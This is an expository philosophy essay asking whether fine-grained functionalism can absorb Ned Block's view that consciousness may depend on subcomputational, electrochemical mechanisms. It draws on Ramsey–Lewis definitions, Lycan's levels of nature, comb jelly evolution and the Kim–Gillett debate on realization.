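# Whether fine-grained functionalism can absorb "meat-based" views of consciousness

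## What do functionalists and defenders of biology disagree about?

Functionalism is a family of theories that define a mental state such as pain by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. Hilary Putnam, David Lewis and others gave the view its modern form in the 1960s. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 33 percent of the philosophers who answered a question about consciousness accepted or leaned towards functionalism, against 22 percent for dualism and 13 percent for the theory that types of mental state are types of brain state. Defenders of biology, who include philosophers and neuroscientists, suspect that consciousness depends on living tissue, or at least on the particular mechanisms at work in brains. The philosopher Ned Block called his own version of this view "meat centric" on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*. The name comes from a comic short story in which machines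 from space are disgusted to discover that some thinking beings are made of meat.

Whether functionalists and defenders of biology are as opposed as they look depends on how much detail a functionalist may include when describing a mental state's causes and effects.

Both sides want to explain phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like for a subject to have an experience, such as tasting a lemon or feeling a burn. Block thinks it can't be defined, only pointed to. In *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Pautz and Stoljar quote his half-joking answer to people who ask what he is talking about, borrowed from Louis Armstrong on jazz, that if you have to ask, you will never know. One way of pointing to it is the story of Mary, who grows up in a black and white room and learns what seeing blue is like when she walks out and sees something blue. Block contrasts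 phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, deciding and reporting. He thinks it may be possible for a machine to have access without experience, and for a simple animal to have experience with very little access. The dispute over functionalism is about phenomenal consciousness, and that is what "consciousness" means here when it has no adjective.

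Functionalists usually start with pain. In the deliberately crude account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and (unless a stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. Anything with a state that does all this can be in pain. The state might be the firing of C-fibres in humans and something in silicon in a Martian. C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre that philosophers have long used as a stand-in for the real neuroscience.

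Multiple realization occurs when different kinds of mechanism fill the same role. A spring mousetrap and a glue trap are an example, because they do the same job by different mechanisms. A difference in material alone is not enough, so a steel corkscrew and a brass one of the same design do not count. Functionalists used multiple realization against the identity theory, which holds that pain is identical to a type of neural state and so implies that a creature without the right nerves could never feel pain.

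### Functional and computational

Early functionalists took their idea of a role from the computer. Putnam proposed that a mind is like a machine whose whole operation can be described by a table with entries of the form "if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>." Block, in *What is functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a two-state machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. In S<sub>1</sub>, a 1 makes it emit "Odd" and go into S<sub>2</sub>. In S<sub>2</sub>, a 1 makes it emit "Even" and go back to S<sub>1</sub>. Being in S<sub>1</sub> consists only in having these relations to inputs, outputs and S<sub>2</sub>, so relays, gears or a clerk could implement the machine. The table must also hold for inputs that never arrive, so a device that merely happened to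 print the right words in the right order would not qualify.

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whatever carries them out. Functionalism as such is a weaker claim, because a functional role can include physical requirements. A heart, for example, is whatever circulates an animal's blood. Hearts are therefore a functional kind, and a multiply realizable one, since a pump made of titanium and plastic can do the job. But a heart has to move blood, and passing through the right sequence of abstract states isn't enough. The odd-even machine's role has no such physical requirement, so a 1 can be a voltage or a tap on the shoulder.

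So a role can be entirely causal without being computational. Someone who thinks consciousness has a role more like the heart's than the odd-even machine's would be a functionalist but would reject computational functionalism. Most of the dispute with defenders of biology is about roles that are causal but not computational.

Block recognizes the gap, telling Carroll that functionalism is "a much broader doctrine" that covers any map of how states affect one another. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws the same distinction in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*. On the bare version, a robot has a mind like ours if its internal mechanisms are enough like ours at an abstract causal level, and one can describe those causes without mentioning computation.

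Other writers conflate functionalism with computational functionalism. *Does neural computation feel like something?* introduces computational functionalism as the thesis that functional roles define mental states, which is the definition of functionalism. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* attributes to functionalists the view that "functional or computational properties" are what is essential to consciousness, as though the two words were interchangeable. The conflation matters only if someone finds an ingredient of consciousness that is not computational, because a refutation of computational functionalism would then look like a refutation of functionalism.

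A similar mistake about machines is to treat a challenge to computational functionalism as a challenge to consciousness in digital systems. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sorts 14 prominent arguments and keeps the two kinds of challenge separate. Even if running the right program is not sufficient for consciousness, some digital machine might still be conscious because its hardware supplies whatever the program leaves out.

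### Roles and realizers

Block's 2026 article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* is based on the distinction between a role and its realizer. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the state or mechanism that occupies that role in a given system. In his example, fragility, the role is to break when struck. Glass and cast iron are both fragile, but for different structural reasons. Glass has no regular crystal planes along which its atoms could slip to relieve stress, so a crack runs straight through. Ordinary grey cast iron is crystalline, but graphite flakes interrupt the metal, and cracks start at the flakes. This difference doesn't matter for deciding how carefully to pack an object. Block asks whether consciousness is like fragility in this respect, or whether its realizer makes a difference beyond the role it occupies.

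Talk of "the pain role" stays loose until somebody writes the role down. The standard method is Lewis's, and it builds on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. It begins with a theory T that relates mental states to inputs, to outputs and to each other. A toy theory with two internal states is enough to see how it works:

*Injury causes pain. Pain causes anxiety and wincing. Anxiety causes pacing.*

Now take out the names of the mental states and put variables in their places. Call the result T(F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub>):

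*Injury causes F<sub>1</sub>. F<sub>1</sub> causes F<sub>2</sub> and wincing. F<sub>2</sub> causes pacing.*

To be in pain is to have some property that occupies the first place in this pattern:

$$x \text{ is in pain} \iff \exists F_1 \exists F_2\,[\,T(F_1, F_2) \text{ and } x \text{ has } F_1\,]$$

(T here is a theory of what goes on in *x*, so the injury is an injury to *x*.) For anxiety, change the last clause to "*x* has F<sub>2</sub>". With *n* states, being in state *i* is having some property that occupies the *i*-th place:

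$$x \text{ is in state } i \iff \exists F_1 \ldots \exists F_n\,[\,T(F_1, \ldots, F_n) \text{ and } x \text{ has } F_i\,]$$

The toy theory describes pain partly in terms of anxiety and anxiety partly in terms of pain. This would be circular if each had to be defined separately, but the formula defines both at once and contains no mental words. It still contains the words "injury", "wincing" and "pacing". Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's version eliminates mental vocabulary but keeps the vocabulary of inputs and outputs.

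In a human, F<sub>1</sub> could be C-fibre firing and F<sub>2</sub> some other neural state. In a robot, they could be the closing of relay A and the closing of relay B. A dent in the robot's casing closes relay A, which jerks its arm back and closes relay B. Relay B then sends the robot rolling up and down the room. If the dent counts as an injury, the jerk as a wince and the rolling as a kind of pacing, then both the human and the robot fit T, and the robot is in pain.

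Hardly anyone would accept that, but the fault is in T, which has three short sentences, and not in the method. Functionalists disagree about which theory should replace it. Lewis used common-sense platitudes about the mind. Others, the psychofunctionalists, would use the best theory that scientific psychology comes up with. Either would have far more places and far more arrows between them, and two relays would not fill it. (One can overdo this, and end with a definition that excludes octopuses.)

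### Is pain the role or the occupant?

The formula tells us when *x* is in pain. It does not tell us which property pain is, and here functionalists split.

Role functionalists identify pain with the higher-level property of having some property that occupies the first place in T. If a human and a Martian both satisfy T, they share that higher-level property, however different they are inside. Lewis and David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who reached the view independently, instead treated the role as a description and identified pain with whatever state it picks out. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis defines a mental state as the occupant of a certain causal role. If pain is by definition the occupant of role R, and physiologists discover that neural state N occupies R, then pain is N.

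Lewis used a combination lock as a comparison. Calling the lock unlocked means that it is in whatever state makes it open at a gentle pull. Someone looks inside, finds a row of slotted discs, and sees that the lock opens when the slots line up. For that lock, being unlocked is having the slots in line. Other locks may work differently. For the same reason, Lewis thought an identity like "pain is C-fibre firing" was contingent, meaning that some other state might have played the role of pain. Block takes up this point in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*.

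If pain is C-fibre firing, as the Lewis–Armstrong view allows, there is no mystery about how it makes people wince, whereas the role functionalist has to explain what the higher-level property causes beyond what the nerve fibres already cause. But the Lewis–Armstrong view gives up much of what made functionalism attractive, because it makes human pain and Martian pain two different states that fit the same description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many functionalists prefer the role view for that reason.

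The slogan "realizers matter" therefore means different things to the two groups. A role functionalist takes it as a denial of her view, because it means that two subjects could have the same role property, and so on her view the same pain, yet differ in what it is like for them, or that one of them could feel nothing. The slogan is close to trivial for Lewis, who identifies the pain with its realizer.

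Lewis can agree with the biological camp that human pain is a neural state and that no silicon system is in that state, but this does not make him its ally. He has not yet said whether the Martian's state, which Martians can call "pain" just as correctly, feels like ours or like anything. Block wants to know this, and a definition that explains how the word "pain" gets its reference will not settle it. A functionalist could easily accept that pain is biological by identifying pain with the state that occupies the role instead of with the role itself, but this would achieve little, because the disagreement about experience would remain. The harder project is to keep identifying pain with the role and include more in that role.

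### Grain and the absorption question

The grain of a functional description is how much detail it includes about a system's causal organization. Suppose, using invented physiology, that C-fibre firing in humans causes anxiety only indirectly. The firing slowly raises the level of some chemical, anxiety begins only when that level passes a threshold, and the chemical lingers after the injury has healed. A new theory, T′, could add a third place to the toy theory T for whatever does the slow rising. Everything that fits T′ also fits T, but the relay robot fits T and not T′, so T′ is finer.

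Two systems are functional duplicates at a grain when they have the same causal organization at that grain, so the human and the robot are duplicates at the grain of T but not at the grain of T′. Suppose the slow climb turns out to be what makes pain hurt. That would refute a functionalist who relied on T alone, but not one who holds T′, who could add that a Martian in whom some quite different stuff climbs slowly would hurt as well.

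Something like this may happen in real people. Block described to Carroll a condition called pseudonormal colour vision, which the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin brought into the debate. Two of the three kinds of cone in the eye are mainly responsible for telling red from green, and each normally has its own pigment. One common form of colour blindness puts the first pigment in both kinds of cone, and another form puts the second in both. A person who inherited both defects would have the pigments swapped. Block says calculations imply that such people must exist, although nobody has identified one. They would sort and name colours much as everyone else does. Under certain assumptions about the wiring behind the cones, red things would look to them as green things look to others, but no one can currently test those assumptions.

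Described only by how they sort and name colours, then, these people are roughly duplicates of their neighbours, yet their experience may be inverted. Adding functional detail helps a functionalist capture this difference only if the two kinds of cone, or the pathways behind them, differ causally in some way other than which pigment they hold. The Ramsey–Lewis method removes the names of the states, so if the two pathways were perfect mirror images, nothing in the description would distinguish them.

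A view is biological here if it holds that consciousness depends on biological features that the right computations alone do not guarantee. John Searle held such a view. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* names Block, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as the people who emphasize biology today. Seth defends what he calls biological naturalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Block, who calls Seth a fellow traveller, claims only that a biological requirement is as plausible as a computational one.

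Suppose defenders of biology are right that consciousness needs some feature of neurons that does not appear in the description of what neurons compute. Computational functionalism is then false, but whether every version of functionalism is false depends on why the feature matters. If it matters because of its causes and effects, a functionalist can include it in T, which produces a stricter theory that fewer machines will satisfy. If it matters for a reason that no list of causes and effects would capture, such as the nature of the material itself, then even the most fine-grained functionalism will leave it out.

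Block's own position seems at first to be one that fine-grained functionalism can absorb. He told Carroll that neurons made with different ions might do just as well, and perhaps even something in silicon, as long as the mechanisms were similar: "I think it's the mechanisms that count." A mechanism consists of parts acting on other parts. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog reply to Block, objects on these grounds that any realizer of a role seems to fill a role itself.

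## Why does Ned Block think the mechanisms below computation may matter?

Block had been arguing for almost thirty years that biology may matter to consciousness when his paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* went online in October 2025. In it, he calls the mechanisms that carry out a brain's computations "subcomputational" because the computational description leaves them out. Block is a physicalist, so if consciousness needs something besides the right computations, he expects it to be one of these mechanisms.

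Carroll suggested to Block that, on his view, it might matter that an abacus and an electronic calculator add the same numbers by different processes, but not whether the abacus is wood or iron. Block agreed, and added that people who do sums on an imagined abacus tend to be off by fives, while people who imagine ordinary digits make mistakes in carrying.

The errors show that the example isn't quite the one Block needs. Someone using an abacus follows a different procedure from someone adding in columns, and a computational functionalist can already count that as a difference in computation. For a purely subcomputational difference, the procedure has to stay the same while the mechanism changes. For example, a circuit could have a switch for every bead, with each switch flipping exactly when its bead would have moved. Block asks whether a change like the one from beads to switches could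 affect consciousness.

### The earlier versions of the argument

In 1995 Block published his distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, and commentators went looking for people who have one without the other. Bogen (1997), in *An example of access-consciousness without phenomenal consciousness?*, suggested patients in whom surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. The right half of such a brain can act sensibly on information that the patient, who speaks from the left half, denies having. It therefore has access of its own, and if it has no experience of its own, it is a case of access alone. (Bogen, a neurosurgeon who knew many of these patients, believed that it does have experience.)

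Block's reply, *Biology versus Computation in the Study of Consciousness*, explains why such cases interested him. He wrote that if phenomenal consciousness is just access, the computational approach to the mind is right, because access is a matter of information processing. But if consciousness has a biological nature, "the realizations are what count", and experience and access should sometimes occur without each other. The best human case he knew of access without experience was a man who had lost nearly all of his primary visual cortex. The man insisted that he was blind and couldn't tell whether the lights were on. Yet he could read words one at a time and recognize faces when they appeared in the upper right of his visual field, and when asked how, he gave answers such as "It clicks."

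If he really had no visual experience, his case would show that phenomenal consciousness isn't the same thing as access. It wouldn't show that phenomenal consciousness is biological, because it might be some other computation. In 1997, Block moved too quickly from the claim that phenomenal consciousness isn't this particular computation to the claim that it isn't a computation at all.

The same reply contains an early answer to the idea that functionalism could absorb biology by adding detail. Block used a hypothesis from the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch that visual experience is activity in certain cells at the back of the brain. The information becomes available for reasoning only when it reaches the front, which takes time, and sometimes it may never arrive. A functionalist could close this gap between experience and access by redefining access to include activity at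 the back, because of what that activity would do if the signal got through. She could do the same for any other gap. Block said that this would give her an "ad hoc gerrymandered notion" of access that no longer picked out a natural kind of information processing.

This complaint is fair against someone who claims that consciousness is information processing and then broadens the term to cover any biological fact that doesn't fit. It is weaker against a functionalist who never made that claim. She can include the causal properties of Crick and Koch's cells in her theory without calling them information processing, and the question is then whether those properties form a natural kind.

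Block's 2009 survey "Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness" compares the view that consciousness is a biological state of the brain with two alternatives. According to global workspace theory, a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts its information widely enough for reasoning, memory and speech to use it. According to higher-order theories, a state becomes conscious when the subject has another state that represents it. Block judged all three by how well they handle the "explanatory gap", which is that nobody knows why the neural basis of an experience is the basis of that experience rather than a different one, or none. He argued that the biological view handles the gap better than the other two, though no theory closes it.

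### Meat-neutral theories

Everyone in this dispute agrees that behaviour alone isn't enough for consciousness. Block made the point long ago with an imagined machine now called Blockhead. Its programmers work out everything a judge could type at each point in a conversation of, say, an hour, and store a sensible reply to each possibility. The machine only looks up its answers. It would need an absurd amount of memory (the computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how much), but it would converse as well as its programmers, and Block takes it as obvious that it isn't conscious.

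Carroll describes the view he has been abandoning as one about inputs and outputs. Blockhead is a good argument against that view, but not against computational functionalism, which also requires the right processing in between. Blockhead fails that requirement because it uses a lookup table. Block therefore needs a further reason to think that anything beneath the processing could matter once the processing is right.

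Block begins by asking why people assume that the mechanisms below computation don't matter. In the 2025 article, he calls most of the leading theories of consciousness "meat-neutral" because they don't restrict what carries out the roles they describe. He includes workspace and higher-order theories, as well as integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. Its supporters aren't computational functionalists, since they deny that running the right program is enough for consciousness, but they don't require anything biological either. Block objects that theorists assume this neutrality from the start without arguing for it.

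The charge looks right about the experimental evidence. A typical experiment flashes a word so briefly that people see it on some trials and miss it on others, and then compares their brain activity. The researchers vary whether the information gets broadcast, while the same neurons are at work on every trial. Such results can support the claim that humans are conscious of what their brains broadcast, but they can't show whether broadcasting would be enough for consciousness in something without neurons.

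Functionalists can answer that if broadcasting already separates the words people see from the words they miss, a condition about chemistry is unnecessary, since one requirement is simpler than two. Block replies that this simplicity is "illusory" if something other than biology can fill the role. The functionalist has then assumed that what consciousness does is what it is, which is the point in dispute. Both sides seem to me too quick. Simplicity is some reason to prefer a theory, but it counts for less here because all the evidence comes from creatures that satisfy both conditions, and nobody has been able to test the one that functionalists leave out.

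### Chemistry between the cells

Block's candidate for the missing condition is electrochemical processing. A signal travels along a neuron as a change in voltage. At a chemical synapse, the neuron releases a neurotransmitter into the narrow gap between it and the next cell. The transmitter binds to receptors on that cell, channels open, and the flow of ions changes the cell's voltage. The brain constantly converts electrical signals into chemical ones and back again, which Block told Carroll was "kind of remarkable". A direct electrical connection would be simpler, and early theorists of the synapse assumed that synapses worked this way. Some do, with current passing directly between cells, but most synapses in the human cortex are chemical.

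Block says he is speculating about why the mechanisms below computation may matter for consciousness. His most specific suggestion in the article is that "fluctuations in the ionic composition of the neurotransmitter soup between neurons" might play a part. He doesn't explain how they would produce experience, and his support for the proposal comes from the history of animals.

### The comb jelly argument

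Comb jellies are transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. They and the sponges are the two candidates for the first lineage to split off from all other living animals. Unlike sponges, comb jellies have neurons. Block writes that in at least one stage of their life, their nervous system is entirely electrical except at its edges, where chemical synapses connect it to sense organs and to the cells that produce movement. He relies on a 2023 study by Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues, who found that neurons in the nerve net of young comb jellies have fused. A single membrane runs from one neuron to the next, so a signal can spread through that part of the net without crossing a synapse.

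Every animal that people regard as a serious candidate for consciousness, from insects to mammals, has an electrochemical nervous system. Comb jellies evolved an electrical one instead and, according to Block, never gave rise to anything more complex. He infers that electrochemical processing may make possible something that electrical processing doesn't, perhaps including consciousness.

Biologists have not settled the family tree this argument depends on. Block told Carroll that until about 2022, most biologists thought sponges were the first animals to branch off. In 2023, researchers reported chromosomal evidence that comb jellies had branched off earlier. By January 2026, Block had heard of newer evidence for sponges but had not yet read it, and he called the situation "a state of flux".

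Block doesn't think much depends on whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first, since comb jellies would be a dead end either way. But the order affects how good a natural experiment they are. If comb jellies branched off first, their nervous system may well have evolved separately from ours, giving us two independent designs, because the sponges on our side of the split have no neurons. If sponges branched off first, comb jellies and humans could have inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and the comb jellies' fused net might be a later modification of a nervous system that already had chemical synapses.

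"Dead end" is also a doubtful description of comb jellies. A listener who commented on Carroll's episode objected that evolution doesn't aim at complexity, and that a surviving lineage this old has been extremely successful. Block only needs the weaker claim that comb jellies didn't lead to complicated animals, but they are a single lineage and could have stayed simple for many reasons.

A comb jelly is also very different from a computer. Its "electrical" signals are movements of ions across a wet membrane, as ours are, whereas a chip's signals are movements of electrons through a solid. But part of the comb jelly's nerve net lacks chemical transmission between cells. At most, we can learn something about that kind of transmission from the comparison, and brains differ from computers in many other ways.

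### Better chemistry or better computation?

A rival explanation, which gives consciousness no special link to chemistry, is that chemical synapses may simply allow better computation. Chemical synapses can strengthen or weaken with use, which is one of the main ways brains learn. The same transmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on the receptors, and inhibition lets a circuit suppress one response in favour of another. Animals with such synapses could learn more and behave more flexibly, and complex bodies and behaviour could have followed.

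According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block grants that some electrical synapses also inhibit, so inhibition doesn't need chemistry. Learning looks more promising for his view, because in brains it depends on chemical synapses. But a reader of the same blog post points out that single-celled organisms learn, and that in 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and Thomas Carew showed that human kidney cells, which have no synapses, retain a trace of chemical signals that arrive at spaced intervals. This may not be learning in the sense that matters for a mind, but it shows that some forms of memory need much less than a brain.

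Block considers the possibility that consciousness consists in certain functions that biology enables. Biology would then have been necessary in the way that feathers may have been necessary for birds to fly. Flying doesn't consist in having feathers, and aeroplanes fly without them. If chemical synapses are like feathers, a machine that achieved learning and inhibition by other means could be conscious. The meat hypothesis is true only if the chemistry contributes something to experience beyond the computation it makes possible.

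The evolutionary record can't separate these possibilities, because the animals with rich chemical signalling between their neurons are also the animals with rich computation. A better test would be a creature that computed as flexibly as a crow using only electrical connections, but evolution doesn't seem to have produced one. Block told Carroll that he had listed several ways in which electrochemical processing might be superior and had concluded that it was "kind of a mystery".

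### AI systems and simple animals

The choice between computations and mechanisms matters most in practice when we judge whether creatures unlike us are conscious. Human beings are the only clear case of consciousness, so Block says we must extrapolate from ourselves to judge anything else. We can look for something that shares our computations or something that shares our subcomputational mechanisms.

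Block treats AI systems and simple animals as competing candidates for consciousness, because evidence that one kind of similarity to humans is what counts helps one candidate and hurts the other. A large language model can discuss a novel and plan a holiday, so it is a much stronger candidate than a bee if we judge by broad cognitive abilities. But the bee has neurons, neurotransmitters and chemical synapses, which the model lacks. If we judge by mechanisms, the bee is the better candidate even if its thoughts are very simple.

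If consciousness requires both our sort of computation and our sort of mechanism, the model isn't conscious and the bee may not be either. If either is enough, the model and the bee could both be conscious. Block's proposal doesn't guarantee that every animal is conscious, since a comb jelly with a largely electrical nervous system would do badly on a test for electrochemical processing. Block titled his reply to Seth "A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)".

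The competition also depends on the assumption that small animals do only unsophisticated computation. *Does consciousness require biology?* notes that neuroscientists study computation in ant brains, and says that the type of computation matters more than the amount. An insect keeps track of where its body is, combines several senses and decides between feeding and fleeing. Someone who thought that consciousness consisted in computations of that type could consider the bee a better candidate than the language model without appealing to neurotransmitters.

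Block told Carroll that if he had to assign probabilities, he would give 50 percent to each basis for extrapolation. He says this split reflects ignorance ("we just don't know which"). A functionalist who thinks there are good independent arguments for her view will start with different probabilities.

### Mechanisms, not material

Block denies that the meat hypothesis is a claim about biological stuff. He told Carroll that he is "not a substrate dependence person" and said that for Seth, by contrast, the material is what's important. That contrast is probably too sharp, because Seth allows that life need not be carbon-based, and *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* credits Seth with an intermediate position called "substrate flexibility". But Block plainly allows for neurons that use other ions.

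This concession does a lot to narrow the distance between him and the functionalists. An impulse travels along a neuron because sodium ions rush in and raise the voltage inside, after which potassium ions flow out and lower it again. If other ions would do, the names "sodium" and "potassium" can come out of the description, and variables can take their place:

$$\exists I_1 \exists I_2\,[\,I_1 \text{ flows in and raises the voltage, and } I_2 \text{ flows out and lowers it}\,]$$

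This applies the Ramsey–Lewis method to ions, as it was earlier applied to pain and anxiety. The formula describes a role, which sodium and potassium occupy in us. Any other pair of ions that behaved in the right way would also satisfy it. A pattern of symbols in a program would not obviously do so, because the formula still describes the role in quite physical terms, such as voltage and flow, much as the toy theory of pain mentioned injury and wincing.

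Critics therefore see the concession as a step back towards functionalism. If it doesn't matter which ions are involved, it is hard to see why they must be ions at all, as long as something else plays the same role. Block partly accepts this when he says that there may be "some silicon way of doing it". If he kept replacing names with variables, he would end up with a requirement about how parts act on one another, which many materials could meet. He could stop earlier and insist, for instance, that the mechanism must involve charged particles moving through a fluid. But he would need a reason to stop there, and neither the comb jellies nor the facts about learning and inhibition provide one.

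The step doesn't take him all the way back to *computational* functionalism, because a system could carry out the brain's computations without anything that flows in and raises a voltage. But many functionalists never disagreed with him about mechanisms as such.

### Lau's complaint

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has written several papers with Block and favours a higher-order theory, was unimpressed by the article. The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* paraphrases his reaction as "Where's the mechanism?" Block says that the mechanisms matter but doesn't identify which one does. The post agrees with this complaint and also asks what problem finding such a mechanism would solve and how anyone would know they had found it. If the mechanism changes behaviour, it presumably does so through the firing of neurons, which neuroscientists already study. If it doesn't, it is hard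 to see how a scientist like Lau could test for it.

Block ends his article by admitting that, if biology is crucial, understanding why will take a breakthrough, and he warns that people who don't see the need for one are less likely to make it. He didn't claim to have made that breakthrough. He claimed only that the biological view is as plausible as the alternative, and he told Carroll that he had no really strong evidence for it.

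This partly succeeds as a defence against Lau. Someone who says only that a question is open doesn't have to answer it, and functionalists also lack a mechanism, because no one has explained why broadcasting information should feel like anything. But a workspace theorist can at least say what broadcasting is, find it in a brain and check whether it correlates with what people report seeing. Block hasn't yet said which changes in the ions between neurons should correlate with which changes in experience, so his proposal can't be checked in the same way.

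## Is every realizer also a role at a lower level?

A functionalist can describe sodium and potassium as filling a role that other ions could also fill, and she can do the same for any mechanism Block might propose. A mechanism carries out a computation only because its parts affect one another in certain ways, and she can add those effects to her theory as a more detailed role. For this reason, *Does consciousness require biology?* suggests that the two sides may disagree only about which layer of functions is crucial.

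The argument has a gap, because a mechanism can occupy a role and matter for some other reason. A key's role is to open a front door, but its owner may treasure it because her grandfather made it, and a copy that opened the same door wouldn't replace it for her. So the functionalist also has to assume that mechanisms matter to experience only through their causes and effects.

### Lycan's levels of nature

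William Lycan built his version of functionalism on this idea in *Form, function and feel* (1981) and *Consciousness* (1987). He objected to dividing everything into two levels, with the mind as software and the brain as hardware. He thought nature has many levels, and that whether something is a role or an occupant is relative to a chosen level. Endicott's *Functionalism, Superduperfunctionalism, and Physicalism* quotes his claim that something is a role rather than an occupant "only modulo a designated level of nature". In Lycan's example, a cell occupies a role in an organ, but the cell itself consists of parts, such as a membrane, a nucleus and mitochondria, each with a function that still smaller parts carry out.

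Lycan also imagined a machine for recognizing faces, which Johnson (2009) describes in detail in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in profile or looking straight ahead. An analyser then codes its features, a librarian searches memory for a match, and a public relations officer gets the mouth to say the name. Inside the analyser, a projector lays a grid over the face and a scanner records each square as a 0 or a 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains chemicals that react to light. Lycan called these workers homunculi, or little people. Each has a simpler job than the one it works for, and nothing at the level of the chemicals looks like a mind. There is no level at which functions stop and mere hardware begins.

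Lycan concluded that the identity theory, which functionalists had treated as their main rival, is a special case of functionalism, because "neuron" is itself a functional term. On his view, someone who identifies pain with a type of neural state is identifying it with a role at the level of neuroanatomy, which he thought implausibly low for the mind. He would presumably have said that Block's "subcomputational" mechanisms are also roles, and that the only issue is whether consciousness should be identified with roles at such a low level.

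Lycan understood functions as purposes established by natural selection, and he admitted that talk of purposes applies less clearly at lower levels. A librarian has a purpose, but a light-sensitive chemical hardly does. To absorb meat-based views, though, functionalism needs causes and effects rather than purposes, and chemicals have causes and effects just as librarians do.

Lycan held that experience depends only on functional roles, though someone could accept all of his levels without agreeing. Closer to Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism* cites a 1997 review in which Frank Jackson reads Lycan as confident that there is nothing more to what an experience is like than its functional role.

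### From a computation down to an ion

Lycan made up his face recognizer, but real neurons can provide an example. One kind of neuron fires when two signals reach it within a fraction of a millisecond of each other, but does not fire when only one arrives. Cells roughly like this help owls locate sounds. The neuron's role is that of an AND gate, which is to fire only when both inputs are active together. The realizer is a cell whose membrane adds up small rises in voltage. A single rise fades before it can have much effect, but two at once reach the cell's firing threshold.

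One level down, the role of a synapse is to produce those small rises in voltage. When an impulse arrives on one side, the synapse slightly and briefly raises the voltage on the other. At a chemical synapse, the realizer is the release of a transmitter, often glutamate, which crosses the gap and binds to receptors. An electrical synapse could also fill the role when it is described this loosely. If Block is right that the chemistry between neurons matters, the functionalist will have to describe the role in more detail, perhaps by including how long the transmitter lingers and which other cells it reaches.

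Glutamate stays outside the receiving cell, so something must turn its arrival into a current. The role at this level is to stay shut until glutamate binds and then let positive ions in. The realizer is an ion channel, a protein that spans the membrane. When glutamate binds to it, the protein changes shape and a pore opens through its middle. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann first recorded the current through single ion channels in 1976.

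At the lowest of the four levels, the role is to carry positive charge into the cell through the open pore, raising the voltage inside. Sodium ions carry most of this charge. Their higher concentration outside the cell and the negative charge inside both drive them in. Lithium ions can pass through many of the same channels, so even this role has more than one possible occupant.

Philosophers of neuroscience describe its explanations in much the same way. Machamer, Darden and Craver, whom Endicott quotes, treat the activation of a sodium channel as a component of the mechanism that changes a neuron's voltage. That mechanism is a component of chemical transmission, which is itself a component of most higher-level mechanisms in the nervous system. So a functionalist who wants to include the brain's chemistry in her theory can use roles that neuroscience already describes. Machamer and colleagues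 also observe that such explanations stop at the lowest level that interests the people giving them, which in neuroscience is usually well above quantum physics. This is sensible, but what interests neuroscientists doesn't show how much detail matters for consciousness.

### Wholes and parts

Each step in the example describes a different thing: a neuron fires, a synapse passes on a signal, a channel opens, and an ion moves. Neither the channel nor the ion fires when two signals arrive together, so it isn't obvious that moving down a level takes us from a role to its realizer.

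Jaegwon Kim made this objection in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). He argued that a role property and its realizer belong to the same object. If C-fibre firing realizes pain, the person who has the pain is the person whose C-fibres are firing. Kim called the difference between role and realizer a difference in order, and reserved "level" for the difference between a whole and its parts. Asking repeatedly for the realizer of a neuron's property therefore never leads to the neuron's channels, because they are parts of the neuron and so different objects.

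Kim insisted on this to defend his earlier argument that if a neural state already causes a wince, the mental property it realizes has nothing left to cause. His critics replied that, by the same reasoning, chemistry would leave neurons nothing to cause and physics would leave chemistry nothing to cause, so only the smallest particles would cause anything. Kim answered that his argument compared properties of a single object, whereas a neuron can do things that none of its parts can do.

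Carl Gillett replied in two papers, from 2002 and 2003, that Kim's picture of realization is "flat" and doesn't fit the sciences. For example, a diamond's hardness belongs to the whole diamond, but scientists explain it by the bonds and positions of its carbon atoms, and no single atom is hard or scratches glass. Gillett holds that the atoms' properties together realize the hardness, so a realizer can belong to a thing's parts. If he is right, Lycan's descent through the levels needs no change.

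If Kim is right, it does need one, but the repair is cheap. The functionalist can describe what the parts do and attribute the whole arrangement to the neuron. For a neuron *x*, part of the finer role might be:

$$\exists y\,\exists z\,[\,y \text{ and } z \text{ are parts of } x,\ y \text{ opens when a signal arrives, and } z \text{ then lets } x \text{ fire}\,]$$

In our neurons, *y* is a channel and *z* is the stretch of membrane where impulses start. Although the formula refers to parts, it defines a property of *x*, as Kim requires. That property is also finer-grained than the AND gate's role, since a cell could fire at the right moments without having parts like these. Endicott allows that one could in principle combine everything known about the parts into one enormously long description of the whole, but he objects that this wouldn't explain anything until someone broke it down again.

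Endicott tells a story about a young man who asks a bank for a loan. When the bank asks how he will repay it, he says that his father will stand in for him, and that if his father can't pay, his grandmother will stand in for his father. He could go on like this through the whole family without the bank finding out whether anyone has any money. Similarly, to understand how a group of neurons occupies the role of recognizing faces, we need to know how its parts work together. It doesn't help to hear that each neuron occupies a role too, and that something else occupies the roles inside it.

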